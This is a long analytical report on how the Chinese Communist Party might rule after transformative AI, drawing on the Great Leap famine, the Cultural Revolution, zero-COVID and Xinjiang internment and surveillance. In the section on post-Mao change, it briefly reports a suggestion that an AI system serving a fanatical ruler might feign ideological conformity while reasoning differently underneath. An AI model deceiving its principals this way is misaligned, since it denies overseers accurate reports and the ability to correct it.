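# What a world led by the Chinese Communist Party after transformative AI would look like

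## The question and how the Party rules China

The Chinese Communist Party (CCP, or "the Party") has ruled mainland China since 1949. China is the only serious rival to the United States in building the most capable AI. Many people who write about that rivalry assume that the world would be far worse off if the Party came out ahead, and they draw conclusions from this about chip exports, safety rules and how fast to build. Whether they are right depends on how people would live if advanced AI gave the Party the leading position in the world, a question that gets less attention.

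The assumption has practical consequences. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from a leading American AI developer, urges Washington to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over Chinese laboratories. (Anthropic competes with those laboratories, so it has a commercial interest in the matter as well as a political one.) The paper also warns that a close race would push companies on both sides to skip prudent safety checks. Anthropic takes this as a reason to build a large lead. Other people take it as a reason not to race at all, and for them a lot turns on how bad losing would really be. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a forum post by a citizen of neither country, asks whether anyone has ever written the justification down. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work; USG is the US government.)

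In this report, transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did, including by doing most human work. The change could come quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. At that pace, the first test of an atomic bomb would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

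Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to the research group Epoch AI. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. Chinese developers also have much less hardware. About 10% of the world's AI computing power has gone to China since 2022, compared with 72% to the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

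### What "Party-led" could mean

People use the phrase for at least three situations, which differ a great deal in how many lives they touch.

The most extreme case is **world control**, in which the Party holds a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on every rival. Everyone alive and everyone born later would be subject to the Party's decisions. It is unclear how such a lead would come about. A commenter on *China won't win the AI race*, a June 2026 essay, complains that most people who invoke the idea have barely examined it, and points out that a country with a large industrial or military edge would still face its enemies' nuclear weapons.

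A second possibility is that the Party becomes **the strongest of several powers**. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives reasons to take this more seriously than world control. A state that built AGI first would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence more efficiently than the alternatives would, and sometimes it might fail. In this world, the Party governs people in China directly. It puts pressure on its neighbours and on countries that depend on its technology, but doesn't police them. Anthropic holds that Chinese exports of surveillance technology have already helped autocrats elsewhere to stifle dissent. Most people outside China keep their own governments, good or bad.

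The third is **secure rule over China alone**. The Party gains little abroad, but AI makes its hold on the mainland nearly unbreakable. This affects about 1.4 billion people, or one in six worldwide. It also requires the least from Chinese AI developers, because a model eight months behind the frontier can still sort far more messages and camera footage than any police force could by hand. Anthropic notes that authoritarian rulers have always depended on human enforcers, and that powerful AI may end that dependence.

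Any of the three could lead to lock-in, in which a regime or a set of values becomes almost impossible to change for a very long time. Dictatorships have so far been changeable because leaders die, soldiers refuse orders, economies fail or foreign powers intervene. After Mao Zedong died in September 1976, for example, his successor arrested four of Mao's closest allies within a month, and the Party turned towards the market a little over two years later. AI could weaken several of these causes of change at once by replacing soldiers and keeping the economy running without workers' consent. A leader would presumably still age, but might leave behind systems built to continue the same policies. World control would be the hardest to reverse, since no outside power would remain to press for change.

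### The party-state

China has a premier, ministries, a legislature and courts. Party bodies direct all of them, along with the army, the media and the schools. The term "party-state" refers to this arrangement.

The Party has about 100 million members. Every five years a congress elects a Central Committee of some 200 full members. That committee formally chooses the Politburo (24 people in 2022), the Politburo's Standing Committee of seven, and the General Secretary at the top. In practice, senior leaders settle the lists before anyone votes. Xi Jinping has been General Secretary since 2012. He is also state president and chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands armed forces that owe their loyalty to the Party.

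AI policy shows how a decision is made and carried out in this system. Under Xi, the Politburo has held a "collective study session" roughly every six weeks, according to a translator's note to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). An outside expert lectures on one policy issue, and Xi gives a speech. The April 2025 session was on AI, and Xi called for self-reliance in chips and software, wide use of AI across the economy, and new laws and risk monitoring. Johnson (2025) describes the next steps in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*. In June, the industry ministry held a meeting to study Xi's latest instructions. In August, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan for spreading AI through industry, science and government, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Cities and provinces had been running their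 own AI programmes, with subsidies and competitions, since 2020.

Johnson sees this as a single state-directed project, which seems right about the direction but seems to overstate the Party's control. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes a much messier industry, in which DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund's side project, and Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a highly ranked model. The Party planned neither, but it can redirect or stop a company once it decides that the company matters.

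The Party exercises much of that power from inside institutions. Its charter calls for a Party cell in any workplace with three or more Party members, and ministries, state companies, universities, hospitals and many private firms have Party committees. In a public university, the Party secretary generally outranks the president. The Party's Organization Department controls senior appointments across the state, and a separate discipline commission investigates members, often before a prosecutor sees the case.

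Courts are part of the same structure, with Party commissions overseeing judges, prosecutors and police together. In January 2017 Zhou Qiang, then president of the Supreme People's Court, told judges to resist judicial independence, which he called a mistaken Western idea. A person with a debt claim or a divorce may well get a competent hearing, but since 1949 nobody has been able to get a court to overrule the Party on something its leaders care about.

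In March 2018 the legislature voted 2,958 to 2 to remove the presidency's two-term limit from the constitution. The limit dated from 1982, when leaders who had lived through Mao's last years wanted to prevent a repeat. Removing it had little legal effect, since the presidency is largely ceremonial and the two posts that carry real power, General Secretary and military chairman, never had a formal limit. But the vote showed that Xi meant to stay in power. He took a third term as General Secretary in 2022, and Associated Press' *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026) reports that he is expected to secure a fourth in about a year.

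Meanwhile, the circle around Xi has shrunk. The Associated Press reported that on 29 October 2026 the leadership promoted the only general left on the Central Military Commission to the Politburo and adopted a resolution on Party discipline and corruption. Mann (2026), in *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers*, counts 33 expulsions from the Party that day and only two of the commission's seven seats filled, one of them by Xi himself. Cowhig (2026), in *2026*, a blog post on these dismissals, writes that Xi has removed more senior figures than any other leader since Mao. This is partly because he has been in office longer, but the numbers are high even for a single five-year term.

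This concentration makes it harder to forecast how the Party will rule. Xi is 73, and successors with different views may be in charge when transformative AI arrives, or ten years after it. Cowhig raises the possibility of a new era of opening and reform after Xi.

### The Party and Chinese culture

"A world led by the Party", "a world led by China" and "a world run on Chinese values" are separate claims that are easy to confuse. Party leaders have an interest in blurring them, since they present the Party as the voice of the nation. But a great many of the people the Party has harmed were Chinese, and almost none of the people it has ruled ever had the chance to vote it in or out.

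Taiwan, which the Party claims as its own territory, is the clearest contrast. Most of its 23 million people share a language and much of their heritage with the mainland. The Kuomintang, the party that lost the civil war to the Communists, ruled the island under martial law until 1987. Taiwan held its first direct presidential election in 1996, and in 2000 the Kuomintang lost the presidential election and handed over power. *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws the natural conclusion that the issue is the system of government much more than "Chinese values".

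The comparison with Taiwan refutes the idea that Chinese culture rules out free institutions, but it does not show that the Party would follow the same path if it became rich and safe. Unlike the mainland, Taiwan is small, relied on American protection, and had rulers who had long promised a constitutional democracy but kept postponing it.

### Security or conformity

Knowing why the Party represses people now helps to forecast how it would behave with much more power. One possible reason is the security motive, which is that these people might threaten the regime's hold on power. The other is the conformity motive, which is that the rulers want shared beliefs or a shared identity as an end in itself. Wealth and security from AI could remove the security motive, but they would not weaken the conformity motive, and AI might give the Party better tools for enforcing conformity.

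*How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* makes a hopeful case. Leaders police speech because it can grow into organised opposition. Suppose that AI far beyond human ability made it common knowledge that nobody could overthrow the government, and that tiny drones could disable anyone who tried violence. The leaders would then have less reason to fear protests or dissident writing, and could in principle forbid rebellion but tolerate most other dissent. The essay concludes only tentatively that society would be somewhat freer than it is today, and it names two problems with the argument: authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed even when firmly entrenched, and free speech that cannot change anything may not be worth very much.

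A commenter under *China won't win the AI race* suggests the opposite outcome, in which the Party realises that AI can enforce loyalty and ideological conformity better than human officials can. The commenter adds that this may misread the Party's true goals. Uncertainty about those goals is the right one to focus on, and the historical record is the main evidence about them.

The two motives should leave different patterns in that record. If officials act mainly for security, they should repress mostly people who can organise, tighten or relax control as the danger changes, and accept outward obedience. A desire for conformity would explain repression that continues after the danger has passed, or interference in things that threaten nobody, such as the language a parent speaks to a child. It would also explain demands that people who were already keeping quiet profess certain beliefs. If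 officials keep up a policy that predictably provokes unrest, their behaviour is hard to explain by security alone.

How far AI would remove the security motive depends on which kind of Party-led future arrives. The Party would be rid of foreign enemies only if it controlled the world, so the argument that its rule would soften is strongest in the case where a mistake would be hardest to undo. In the other two cases, rivals would remain, and leaders could go on treating critics as agents of a foreign power.

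Leaders can also fear people inside the regime, and drones that stop a riot would not obviously reassure a leader who distrusts the high command. If the purges of 2026 reflect distrust (the official reason is discipline and corruption), Xi has remained insecure despite more than a decade of growing personal power. Weapons that need no generals might make him feel safer, but he might equally come to distrust whoever runs the AI. *China won't win the AI race*, which was inspired by the political scientist Victor Shih, proposes that the Party would regard very capable AI as a threat to its rule comparable to an invasion.

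A test of motives has limits, partly because the motives mix. Party doctrine mixes them deliberately. The national security concept that Xi introduced in 2014 lists cultural security beside political and military security, and an official who thinks in those terms can see an independent church as dangerous simply because it is independent. The useful question for a forecast is whether any amount of safety would satisfy such an official.

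Evidence about what leaders think is also poor. Most of the Party's central archives are closed, and the foreign ministry opened part of its own archive in the 2000s but later withdrew much of the material. Official accounts of meetings reveal little. Xinhua reported that Politburo members "listened studiously" to the AI lecture of April 2025 and held a discussion, but it reported only Xi's remarks. Outsiders mostly have to infer leaders' views from their conduct, public speeches and occasional leaks.

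Finally, the Party has so far governed only a poor or middle-income country with at least one stronger rival, so there is no direct evidence of how it would rule if China were rich and unchallenged. Habits formed under scarcity might fade, or they might be what the leaders wanted all along. The closest evidence comes from periods when the Party had relatively little to fear, and from other authoritarian states that already live on wealth their people did not have to work for.

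## The Great Leap famine and the Cultural Revolution

In early 1958 the Party had less to fear at home than at almost any other time in its first three decades of rule. It had won the civil war and fought American troops to a stalemate in Korea. Grain harvests had grown almost every year since 1949, and in 1957 a campaign against "rightists" had silenced most of the intellectuals who criticised the Party in public. Over the next four years, Party policy caused the deadliest famine in recorded history. In 1966 Mao started the Cultural Revolution, which ended only after he died. Both disasters are evidence against the idea that a secure Party would rule gently, but the famine was partly a mistake, and its effects are not easy to separate from those of the Party's motives.

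### From communes to famine

The Great Leap Forward was Mao's plan to industrialise a farming country within a few years. The leaders rushed it partly because they believed communism was near. By the end of 1958 officials had merged nearly all rural households into about 26,000 people's communes. The communes owned the land and stored the harvest, and peasants ate in communal kitchens. Tens of millions of people stopped farming to smelt steel or build dams. Families could not keep their own grain, trade food or move elsewhere, so if a harvest failed they had to rely on the government for food.

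Local officials competed to report record harvests, hoping for promotion and fearing punishment if they fell behind, according to the World Peace Foundation's *Mao's Great Leap Forward Famine in Perspective*. The government announced a 1958 grain harvest of 375 million tons. Chinese statisticians later put the harvest at about 200 million tons, barely more than the year before.

The state took part of each harvest through compulsory purchase, known as procurement. This grain fed the cities, paid for foreign machinery and filled reserves. In 1959 grain output per person fell by about 15%, but the state's share of the harvest rose by more than a quarter, according to figures in Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), *The Institutional Causes of China’s Great Famine, 1959-1961*. Village stores ran out early in 1960, and deaths peaked that spring.

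The Party had a chance to change course in July 1959, when its leaders met at the mountain resort of Lushan. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, wrote Mao a private letter about exaggerated reports and waste. Meng and colleagues know of no other top leader who voiced concern about a possible famine. Mao circulated the letter, accused Peng of leading an anti-Party clique, and replaced him. A nationwide campaign then punished more than three million officials and Party members for "right opportunism". After that, an official who reported hunger risked being accused of a political crime. Other leaders had argued that if output really was down, the cause was weak enforcement of collective farming. Procurement that autumn took no account of Peng's warning.

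The government began to respond systematically only in the summer of 1960, after many of the deaths had already occurred. It sent workers back to their villages, cut urban rations and let families cook for themselves and grow sweet potatoes on small plots. In 1961 it moved large amounts of grain into the countryside, used up 30 million tons of reserves and began importing more grain than it exported. Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, told a meeting of 7,000 officials in January 1962 that the disaster was 30% natural and 70% human. The public, however, was told that the weather and corrupt local officials were to blame.

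Estimates of the famine's death toll run from 16.5 million (Ansley Coale, 1981) through 30 million (Judith Banister, 1987) to 45 million (Frank Dikötter, 2010). The World Peace Foundation uses 36 million. That is between one in forty and one in fifteen of China's people. The range is wide because many deaths were never registered, and the government played down the ones that were. Demographers work backwards from later censuses, and their estimates depend on how many deaths they treat as normal for the time and how many babies they think were born and died unrecorded. Dikötter relied on Party archives instead. Some counts also cover only 1959 to 1961, while others cover 1958 to 1962.

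### Why fertile regions starved

Meng and colleagues argue that the countryside as a whole had enough to eat during the famine. A fall in the harvest followed by excessive state procurement, a common explanation, therefore could not have caused the famine on its own, they say. After procurement, the 1959 harvest left rural people an average of 2,329 calories a day. They estimate that people needed 804 calories a day to stay alive, averaged across all ages, and 1,871 for heavy labour and healthy growth in children. The lower figure looks very low, but average supplies exceeded the higher one too. To push the average below survival level, the state would have had to take 73% of the harvest, three to four times the share it reported taking. So some villages must have had far less food than others.

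To find out which ones, Meng and colleagues compared 19 of the 24 provinces. They distrusted harvest reports from the Leap years, so they estimated each province's output from its weather, soil, land area and rural population. They based the estimates on years outside the Leap, when these factors explained 93% of the variation in output. They then related estimated output to deaths in the following year, holding total and urban population constant.

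In normal years, the study found no clear relationship between a province's grain production per person and its death rate. In the famine years, provinces that grew more grain per person had higher death rates. A province one standard deviation more productive than another had mortality about half a standard deviation higher.

A second test used the 1990 census, which nobody in 1960 could have falsified. The census recorded how many people born in each year were still alive in each county. Across 511 counties, those with better conditions for growing grain had fewer survivors born in the famine years, even compared with other counties in the same province.

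Meng and colleagues tested whether the fertile provinces had more radical leaders, using five indicators of zeal, including the scale of the 1957 purges and the share of people eating in communal kitchens. The fertile provinces were, if anything, slightly less zealous. Zeal may still have contributed to the famine, since they cite an estimate by Kung and Chen that radicalism explains about 16% of the deaths by raising procurement.

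Their own explanation is the way planners set quotas. The government aimed to take everything a region produced above what its people needed. It fixed the amount in advance, using harvest figures that were often two or more years old, and did not adjust it when the harvest came in. The arithmetic is simple:

- quota = expected harvest − subsistence needs
- food left = actual harvest − quota = subsistence needs − (expected harvest − actual harvest)

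The people who grew the grain therefore bear the whole shortfall. A fertile region loses more tons in a bad year than a poor one, so its shortfall is larger.

Meng and colleagues illustrate this with two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of food. Harvests are normal in four years out of five and 20% lower in the fifth. The planners want each place to have the same average amount, about 134 tons, and set quotas to match.

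| Tons of grain | Region A (fertile) | Region B (poorer) | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Bad harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Fixed quota | gives 106 | gives 29 | receives 134 |
| Food in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Food in a bad year | **94** | 107 | 134 |

In the bad year the country has 336 tons of food and needs 300. Equal shares would give the city and each of the two farming regions 112 tons. The farming regions instead average 100.5 tons, which is just enough to live on. But Region A, which grew the most, falls below subsistence, while people in the city eat as usual.

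Meng and colleagues applied this to the real provinces and found that deaths rose with the gap between expected and actual output. They estimate that the quota system explains 32% to 43% of the famine's excess deaths. With no gap, their model predicts a death rate of about 10.3 per thousand, close to the 10.7 of the three years before the famine.

The national percentage is less certain than the pattern across regions. The main sample omits Sichuan, where the World Peace Foundation counts 10.3 million deaths, more than in any other province and 29% of its national total. Meng and colleagues calculate that their 19 provinces cover about 87% of famine deaths, but they can cover at most 71% if Sichuan accounts for 29%. The expected harvests are also reconstructed, since nobody has the planners' actual forecasts for every province.

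Still, a large share of the victims probably died because of a badly designed system that nobody intended to be lethal. In 1957 Mao had warned officials against "Stalin's mistake" of taking too much grain and turning the peasants against the government. Peasants were the Party's main supporters, so starving them did not make it more secure.

The punishment of critics reveals more about motives. Mao may have seen Peng, a popular marshal, as a rival, which would fit the security motive. But the campaign after Lushan also reached ordinary officials who could not have threatened anyone, and they had to profess confidence in a policy they could see failing.

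### The Cultural Revolution

After the famine, Liu Shaoqi and Deng Xiaoping, the Party's general secretary, ran much of the recovery. Mao came to believe they were leading China back to capitalism. He launched the Cultural Revolution in May 1966 to remove such people from the Party and change how the whole population thought. Students formed Red Guard groups, which beat and humiliated teachers, searched homes and destroyed temples and books. In 1967 rival factions seized local governments and fought each other, sometimes with army weapons. Liu died in custody in 1969. Red Guards seized and beat Peng Dehuai, who died in custody in 1974.

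From 1968 Mao used the army to restore order and sent millions of young townspeople to live in villages. New local authorities hunted for hidden class enemies. Based on local histories and internal investigations, an estimated 1.1 to 1.6 million people died, and another 22 to 30 million suffered some direct form of political persecution. The authorities, rather than rebels, killed the great majority of them. The death rate was well below that of Stalin's purges in the late 1930s. The violence had eased by the early 1970s, but the Cultural Revolution formally ended only after Mao's death in 1976 and the arrest of his allies.

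The Cultural Revolution is stronger evidence of a conformity motive than the famine is. Red Guards and officials persecuted people for having landlord grandparents, owning foreign books or showing too little enthusiasm. A ruler who cared only about the regime's survival is unlikely to have wrecked its administration and purged much of its leadership. Mao's personal security is harder to rule out as a motive, because the campaign destroyed the men most able to replace him.

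### Fanaticism as a tail risk

Even if the Party usually governs tolerably, the tail risk of another leader like Mao (a small chance of an outcome far worse than the expected one) could account for much of the expected harm from a future it leads.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a 2026 essay by David Althaus and co-authors, makes the general version of this argument. It defines fanaticism by a "fanatical triad": absolute certainty about facts and morals, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. Someone with only one of these traits is much less dangerous. For example, a Nazi who could change his mind in response to evidence might abandon Nazism.

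Althaus and co-authors then list the ten worst cases of deliberate mass killing since 1800, which account for 181 million of the 266 million deaths in 116 large atrocities. They judge fanaticism to have been a major cause of eight of the ten, including those under Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They say that they are not historians and that many of their classifications are debatable, but the Holocaust and Stalin's terror would be hard to classify any other way.

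A commenter under the essay argues that unequal power explains mass killing better than belief does, citing the Mongol conquests and Western colonialism. A co-author replies that the United States was dominant from about 1990 to 2015 without committing mass atrocities on anything like that scale, so the values of whoever holds power matter more. If the commenter is right, a decisive strategic advantage would be dangerous in anyone's hands, including the Party's, whereas the co-author's reply implies that the danger depends on what the Party's leaders want. Colonialism and the American example suggest that both are partly right.

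The list leaves out the Great Leap famine, in which, according to the essay, around 30 million people died. Althaus and co-authors count only intentional deaths, and they treat the famine as the unintended result of "delusional agricultural theories". They include the Soviet famine in Ukraine because they hold that Stalin deliberately made it worse. Mao's China is still among the ten for its deliberate killings alone. They focus on intentional deaths because these best reveal what people want as an end in itself. They expect this to matter more as technology improves, since a civilisation with very advanced technology would suffer few accidental famines but could carry out its rulers' wishes in full.

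The exclusion makes sense for a list of that kind, because there is little sign that Mao wanted peasants to starve. But "accidental" describes the first months of the famine much better than the worst ones. By August 1959 Mao had punished his own defence minister for warning him, and mortality peaked the following spring. Many of the later deaths seem to fit what criminal law calls recklessness, which falls between murder and accident. Such recklessness shows that the leaders cared more about their authority and the correctness of their policy than about finding out whether people were starving.

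The argument from advanced technology is also weaker for the early years of transformative AI, when a government would be reorganising an economy very quickly around untried systems, much as the Party did in 1958.

The essay includes a survey on whether people would want extreme punishment to last forever. It covered 3,082 adults in six countries, 1,084 of whom passed checks for attention and consistency. It counted people who agreed that humanity should create hell if it did not exist, chose "forever" for how long the worst people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved this. All three conditions were met by 11–14% of people in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and by 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

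Readers questioned the data, especially for China. One pointed to a table in which a quarter of Chinese respondents thought that at least 58% of humanity deserved eternal torment. The authors answered that the table included people who had failed the checks. After filtering, a quarter still thought that at least 10% of humanity deserved it, which remains remarkable. The reader replied that a sample with so many careless answers probably kept some after filtering. The authors countered that random clicking would rarely satisfy all three conditions. Someone choosing uniformly at random would indeed pass only about 4% of the time, but people who rush through a survey often pick extreme answers or agree with everything, and they would pass more often. The American and British respondents also came from a different recruitment panel than the rest, which may explain part of the gap between countries.

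Even a perfect survey of this kind would be weak evidence about a Party-led future. The respondents were members of the public, who do not choose China's leaders, and the results for China resemble those for Turkey and Saudi Arabia, whose political systems are very different.

Althaus and co-authors are fairly reassuring about today's Party. They name only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies. They think the Party long ago replaced Mao's fanaticism with "pragmatic technocracy", although it remains authoritarian and systematically enforces ideological conformity. They guess that 5–25% of Party members are true believers and that most are careerists, and they cite a Pew finding that 40% of members believe in feng shui, which is incompatible with Marxism. But they also say that an authoritarian state can become totalitarian fairly easily, because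 the ruler only has to strengthen existing means of control. The size of the tail risk depends on what would stop a future leader from doing that.

### What has changed since Mao

The Party did condemn much of what Mao had done. In June 1981 its Central Committee adopted a resolution on history that held Mao responsible for the Cultural Revolution, described it as the worst setback since 1949, and called the verdict against Peng Dehuai entirely wrong. The resolution protected Mao's standing by ranking his achievements above his errors, and it gave no death toll for the famine, which it blamed partly on natural disasters and the Soviet Union. Even so, ruling parties rarely write their founders' failures into official doctrine. The Party's 1982 charter, adopted in the same year as the presidential term limits, also banned personality cults.

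Xi has kept the 1981 verdict but made it harder to discuss. A 2021 resolution on history upheld it and dealt with Mao's errors in a few lines. Since 2013 the Party has campaigned against "historical nihilism", its name for accounts of the past that damage its legitimacy, and since 2021 people who defame "heroes and martyrs" can go to prison for up to three years. Mainland readers cannot legally buy *Tombstone*, by the Chinese journalist Yang Jisheng, which the World Peace Foundation calls the definitive account of the famine. During the famine, villagers often believed that only their own district was starving. A generation of officials who know little about Lushan would be slower to recognise a similar episode.

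The Party's decades of pragmatism are better evidence that it has changed than any resolution. After the famine, the state cut procurement from almost 30% of the harvest in 1960 to about 10% by 1965, and it never brought back the Leap's most extreme policies. Since 1978, the Party has usually tried reforms in a few places before extending them, and hundreds of millions of people have escaped poverty. The period since 1978 is already much longer than Mao's 27 years in power.

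But it began under leaders who had suffered from one-man rule and deliberately shared power. Xi suffered too (Mao purged his father in 1962, and Xi spent seven years of his youth in a poor village), yet he has concentrated power again. According to Meng and colleagues, Mao cut meetings of the Politburo's Standing Committee from twice a week to six times a year during the Leap. Nothing suggests that Xi has gone that far, but his repeated purges give the remaining officials good reason not to bring him bad news.

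AI could almost entirely remove one cause of the famine, poor information about harvests. In the 1950s the government often needed more than a year to find out how much grain a region had grown. It fixed quotas partly to discourage lying, because local officials gained less from false reports if those reports did not change what they owed. With satellites and good models, planners could measure a harvest directly and adjust quotas within days, which would have saved Region A in the example above. An economy made rich by AI would also have far more to spare in a bad year. Another famine on the scale of 1960 therefore looks very unlikely.

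But better measurement would not have made Mao believe the reports. The leaders who dismissed Peng could have dismissed a forecast just as easily, or punished the engineers who produced it. Althaus and co-authors suggest that an AI system serving a fanatical ruler might learn to display ideological conformity while reasoning accurately underneath. The ruler could then own an excellent forecasting system and still not get accurate forecasts from it.

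China's exit from zero-COVID is a recent example of a policy that changed too late even though good information was available. From early 2020 the Party tried to stop all transmission of the virus, and for two years this saved a great many lives. By the end of 2021 China had recorded fewer than 5,000 deaths, against more than 800,000 in the United States. The Omicron variant then spread too easily for the policy to work without intolerable harm. In spring 2022 officials confined most of Shanghai's 25 million people for about two months, and some ran short of food. When the head of the World Health Organization said in May that the policy was unsustainable, Chinese censors removed the remarks.

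Xi had tied his reputation to the policy and defended it again at the Party congress in October. Protests broke out in several cities in late November, and on 7 December the government dropped most of the controls. It was winter, and only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster. Most outside estimates put deaths over the next two months at one to two million, while the official count of hospital deaths was about 83,000.

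The comparison with the Leap is limited. Many of these people might have died under any reopening, and the toll was around 0.1% of the population, a small fraction of the famine's. The Party also reversed course within two weeks of the protests, whereas Mao's government took about a year to respond after Lushan. But in both cases the leader's prestige was tied to a policy, the Party censored the policy's critics, and officials lost months they could have used to prepare.

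The protests seem to have hastened the reversal, though they were probably not the only reason for it, since the economy was suffering and the virus was already escaping control. Worry about losing the peasants' support also shaped the Party's behaviour after the famine. In both cases the leaders' insecurity helped to correct a mistake. If AI made protest harmless to the Party, it would remove one reason to repress people, but also one of the few pressures that have made the Party abandon a failing policy.

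## Xinjiang and the policy of a single national identity

The Party's campaign in Xinjiang is closer to what a technically advanced party-state could do than anything from the Mao era. Starting in 2017, officials detained a large share of the region's Muslim minorities, using cameras, phone data and home visits to help decide whom to detain. The campaign followed real terrorist attacks, so a security motive explains at least part of it. That motive is harder to apply to a March 2026 law that promotes a single national identity among minorities all over China, because most of them have never attacked anyone.

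### From riots to internment

Xinjiang, in the far north-west, covers a sixth of China and has about 26 million people. The Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people who speak a Turkic language, made up over 75% of the population in 1953 and make up about 45% now. Han Chinese, the national majority, have grown from 7% to about 42%, largely through migration that the government encouraged.

In July 2009 a Uyghur protest in Urumqi, the regional capital, turned into riots. Officials counted 197 dead, most of them Han. In October 2013 a car attack beside Tiananmen Square in Beijing killed two tourists. Attackers with knives killed 31 people at Kunming railway station in March 2014, and two months later bombers killed 39 at an Urumqi market. Some Uyghurs were also fighting for armed groups in Syria and Afghanistan.

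The government launched a "Strike Hard" campaign against terrorism in May 2014. By its own figures, over roughly the next five years it arrested 12,995 terrorists in Xinjiang, seized 2,052 explosive devices and punished 30,645 people for illegal religious activities. The UN human rights office's assessment of the campaign, OHCHR (2022), found the legal definitions of terrorism and extremism so vague that they could cover peaceful protest or ordinary religious practice. In late 2014 local authorities began circulating a list of 75 signs of religious extremism, which included young men having big beards and people suddenly giving up alcohol and cigarettes.

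Mass internment began in April 2017, when police started sending people to what the government calls vocational education and training centres. Regional law did not authorise the centres until October 2018. Former detainees told the UN human rights office (OHCHR) that armed guards kept them inside, that they had no lawyer, and that nobody told them how long they would stay, which was usually between two and 18 months. The official curriculum was Mandarin, law, job skills and "deradicalization", and detainees described a lot of political teaching and self-criticism.

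A leaked spreadsheet known as the Karakax List gives the reasons for interning 311 people from one district. The reasons include having too many children, wearing a veil, and applying for a passport without then leaving the country. Some former detainees said officials told them there was a quota to fill. Local officials may therefore have detained more people than leaders in Beijing considered dangerous, much as local officials in 1958 exaggerated grain harvests.

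### How many people

The Chinese government has never published the total number of people detained in Xinjiang. It told a UN committee that it could not, because people were "continuously coming and going". The committee had noted estimates ranging from tens of thousands to over a million.

The higher estimates rest mainly on leaked local records that list residents and their detention status. Researchers calculate the share of people detained in a county or township and apply it more widely. The most complete record covers about 286,000 people, nearly the entire population of Konasheher county in southern Xinjiang. It implies that 12.3% to 12.7% of adults from ethnic minorities were in some form of detention in 2018. Other records give 10% to 20%. Xinjiang has roughly 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. If two-thirds of them are adults, a detention rate of 12.5% across the region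 would mean about 1.1 million detainees.

That calculation could be too high, because the south is more heavily Uyghur than the rest of the region and the campaign may have been harsher there. It also counts people in prisons and police cells along with those in the training centres. But it covers only one moment, and more people than that passed through over three years. Satellite images show many new compounds with watchtowers and high walls, but not how full they were. OHCHR declined to endorse any total. It concluded from official documents, leaked files and 40 in-depth interviews that the centres held "a substantial proportion" of the region's Muslim minorities between 2017 and 2019. A peak of several hundred thousand to a little over a million detainees seems most likely, and even the low end is dozens of times the number of terrorists the government says it arrested.

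### Prisons and labour transfers

In December 2019 the head of the regional government announced that all the trainees had "graduated". OHCHR could not confirm that the centres had closed, but found that detention had shifted towards formal imprisonment. Xinjiang's courts sentenced 86,655 people to five years or more in 2017, over ten times as many as in 2016. The published figures do not separate terrorism cases from ordinary crime. Chinese courts convict about 99.9% of defendants, so a trial offered little protection. A person sentenced to 15 years in 2017 will be in prison until 2032. CECC's *Draft Ethnic Unity Law*, an analysis from a US congressional commission on China, says mass detentions were continuing when the government unveiled the draft law in September 2025.

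Officials also run labour transfers, which move rural people into factory and farm jobs in Xinjiang or other provinces. The government describes these as poverty relief, and many of the workers presumably want the wages. But "resisting current policies and regulations" was second on the list of 75 signs, which makes a job offer from an official hard to refuse. OHCHR found indications of coercion in the schemes. Since June 2022 the United States has barred imports from Xinjiang unless the importer can show that they were made without forced labour.

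### The policing platform

Police in Xinjiang used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to help choose many of their targets. The best account of it is Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The organisation obtained the phone app that officers used to communicate with the platform, and Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered the app to find out what it required officers to do.

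The platform collected data from surveillance cameras, checkpoints, parcel deliveries, and sensors that picked up the identifying codes of nearby phones and computers. Officials added more by hand during home visits, including a person's blood type and the colour of their car. When something broke one of its rules, the platform sent an "investigative mission" to an officer.

| What the platform flagged | Data it used | What the officer had to find out |
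|---|---|---|
| Unusual electricity use | Household meter readings | Whether the cause was a new appliance, renovation, farming, or tools with no domestic use |
| A driver who was not the car's owner | Filling stations that scan number plates and ID cards | Why the two people differed |
| Someone who had left their registered home area | Movements of phones, ID cards and vehicles | Where they had gone, why, and who was with them |
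| A phone that had gone "off-grid" | Phone location data | Why it had disappeared |

In many of these cases the officer also recorded whether the person used any of 51 suspicious internet tools, mostly foreign messaging apps such as WhatsApp and software for getting around censorship. The officer then filled in a form and noted whether the police should investigate further. The platform also raised alerts at checkpoints, where the app gave one of three instructions: collect information, hold the person for questioning, or arrest them immediately. One woman living abroad said that police found WhatsApp on her husband's phone and demanded a receipt because he had told them the app came preinstalled. She sent one, but they took him to a camp anyway.

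Human Rights Watch learned what officers had to do, but it could not log in to the app or reach the platform's servers, so it did not learn how many of the people officers investigated ended up in detention. Much of the platform seemed to run on simple "if this, then that" rules and to be less sophisticated than officials claimed.

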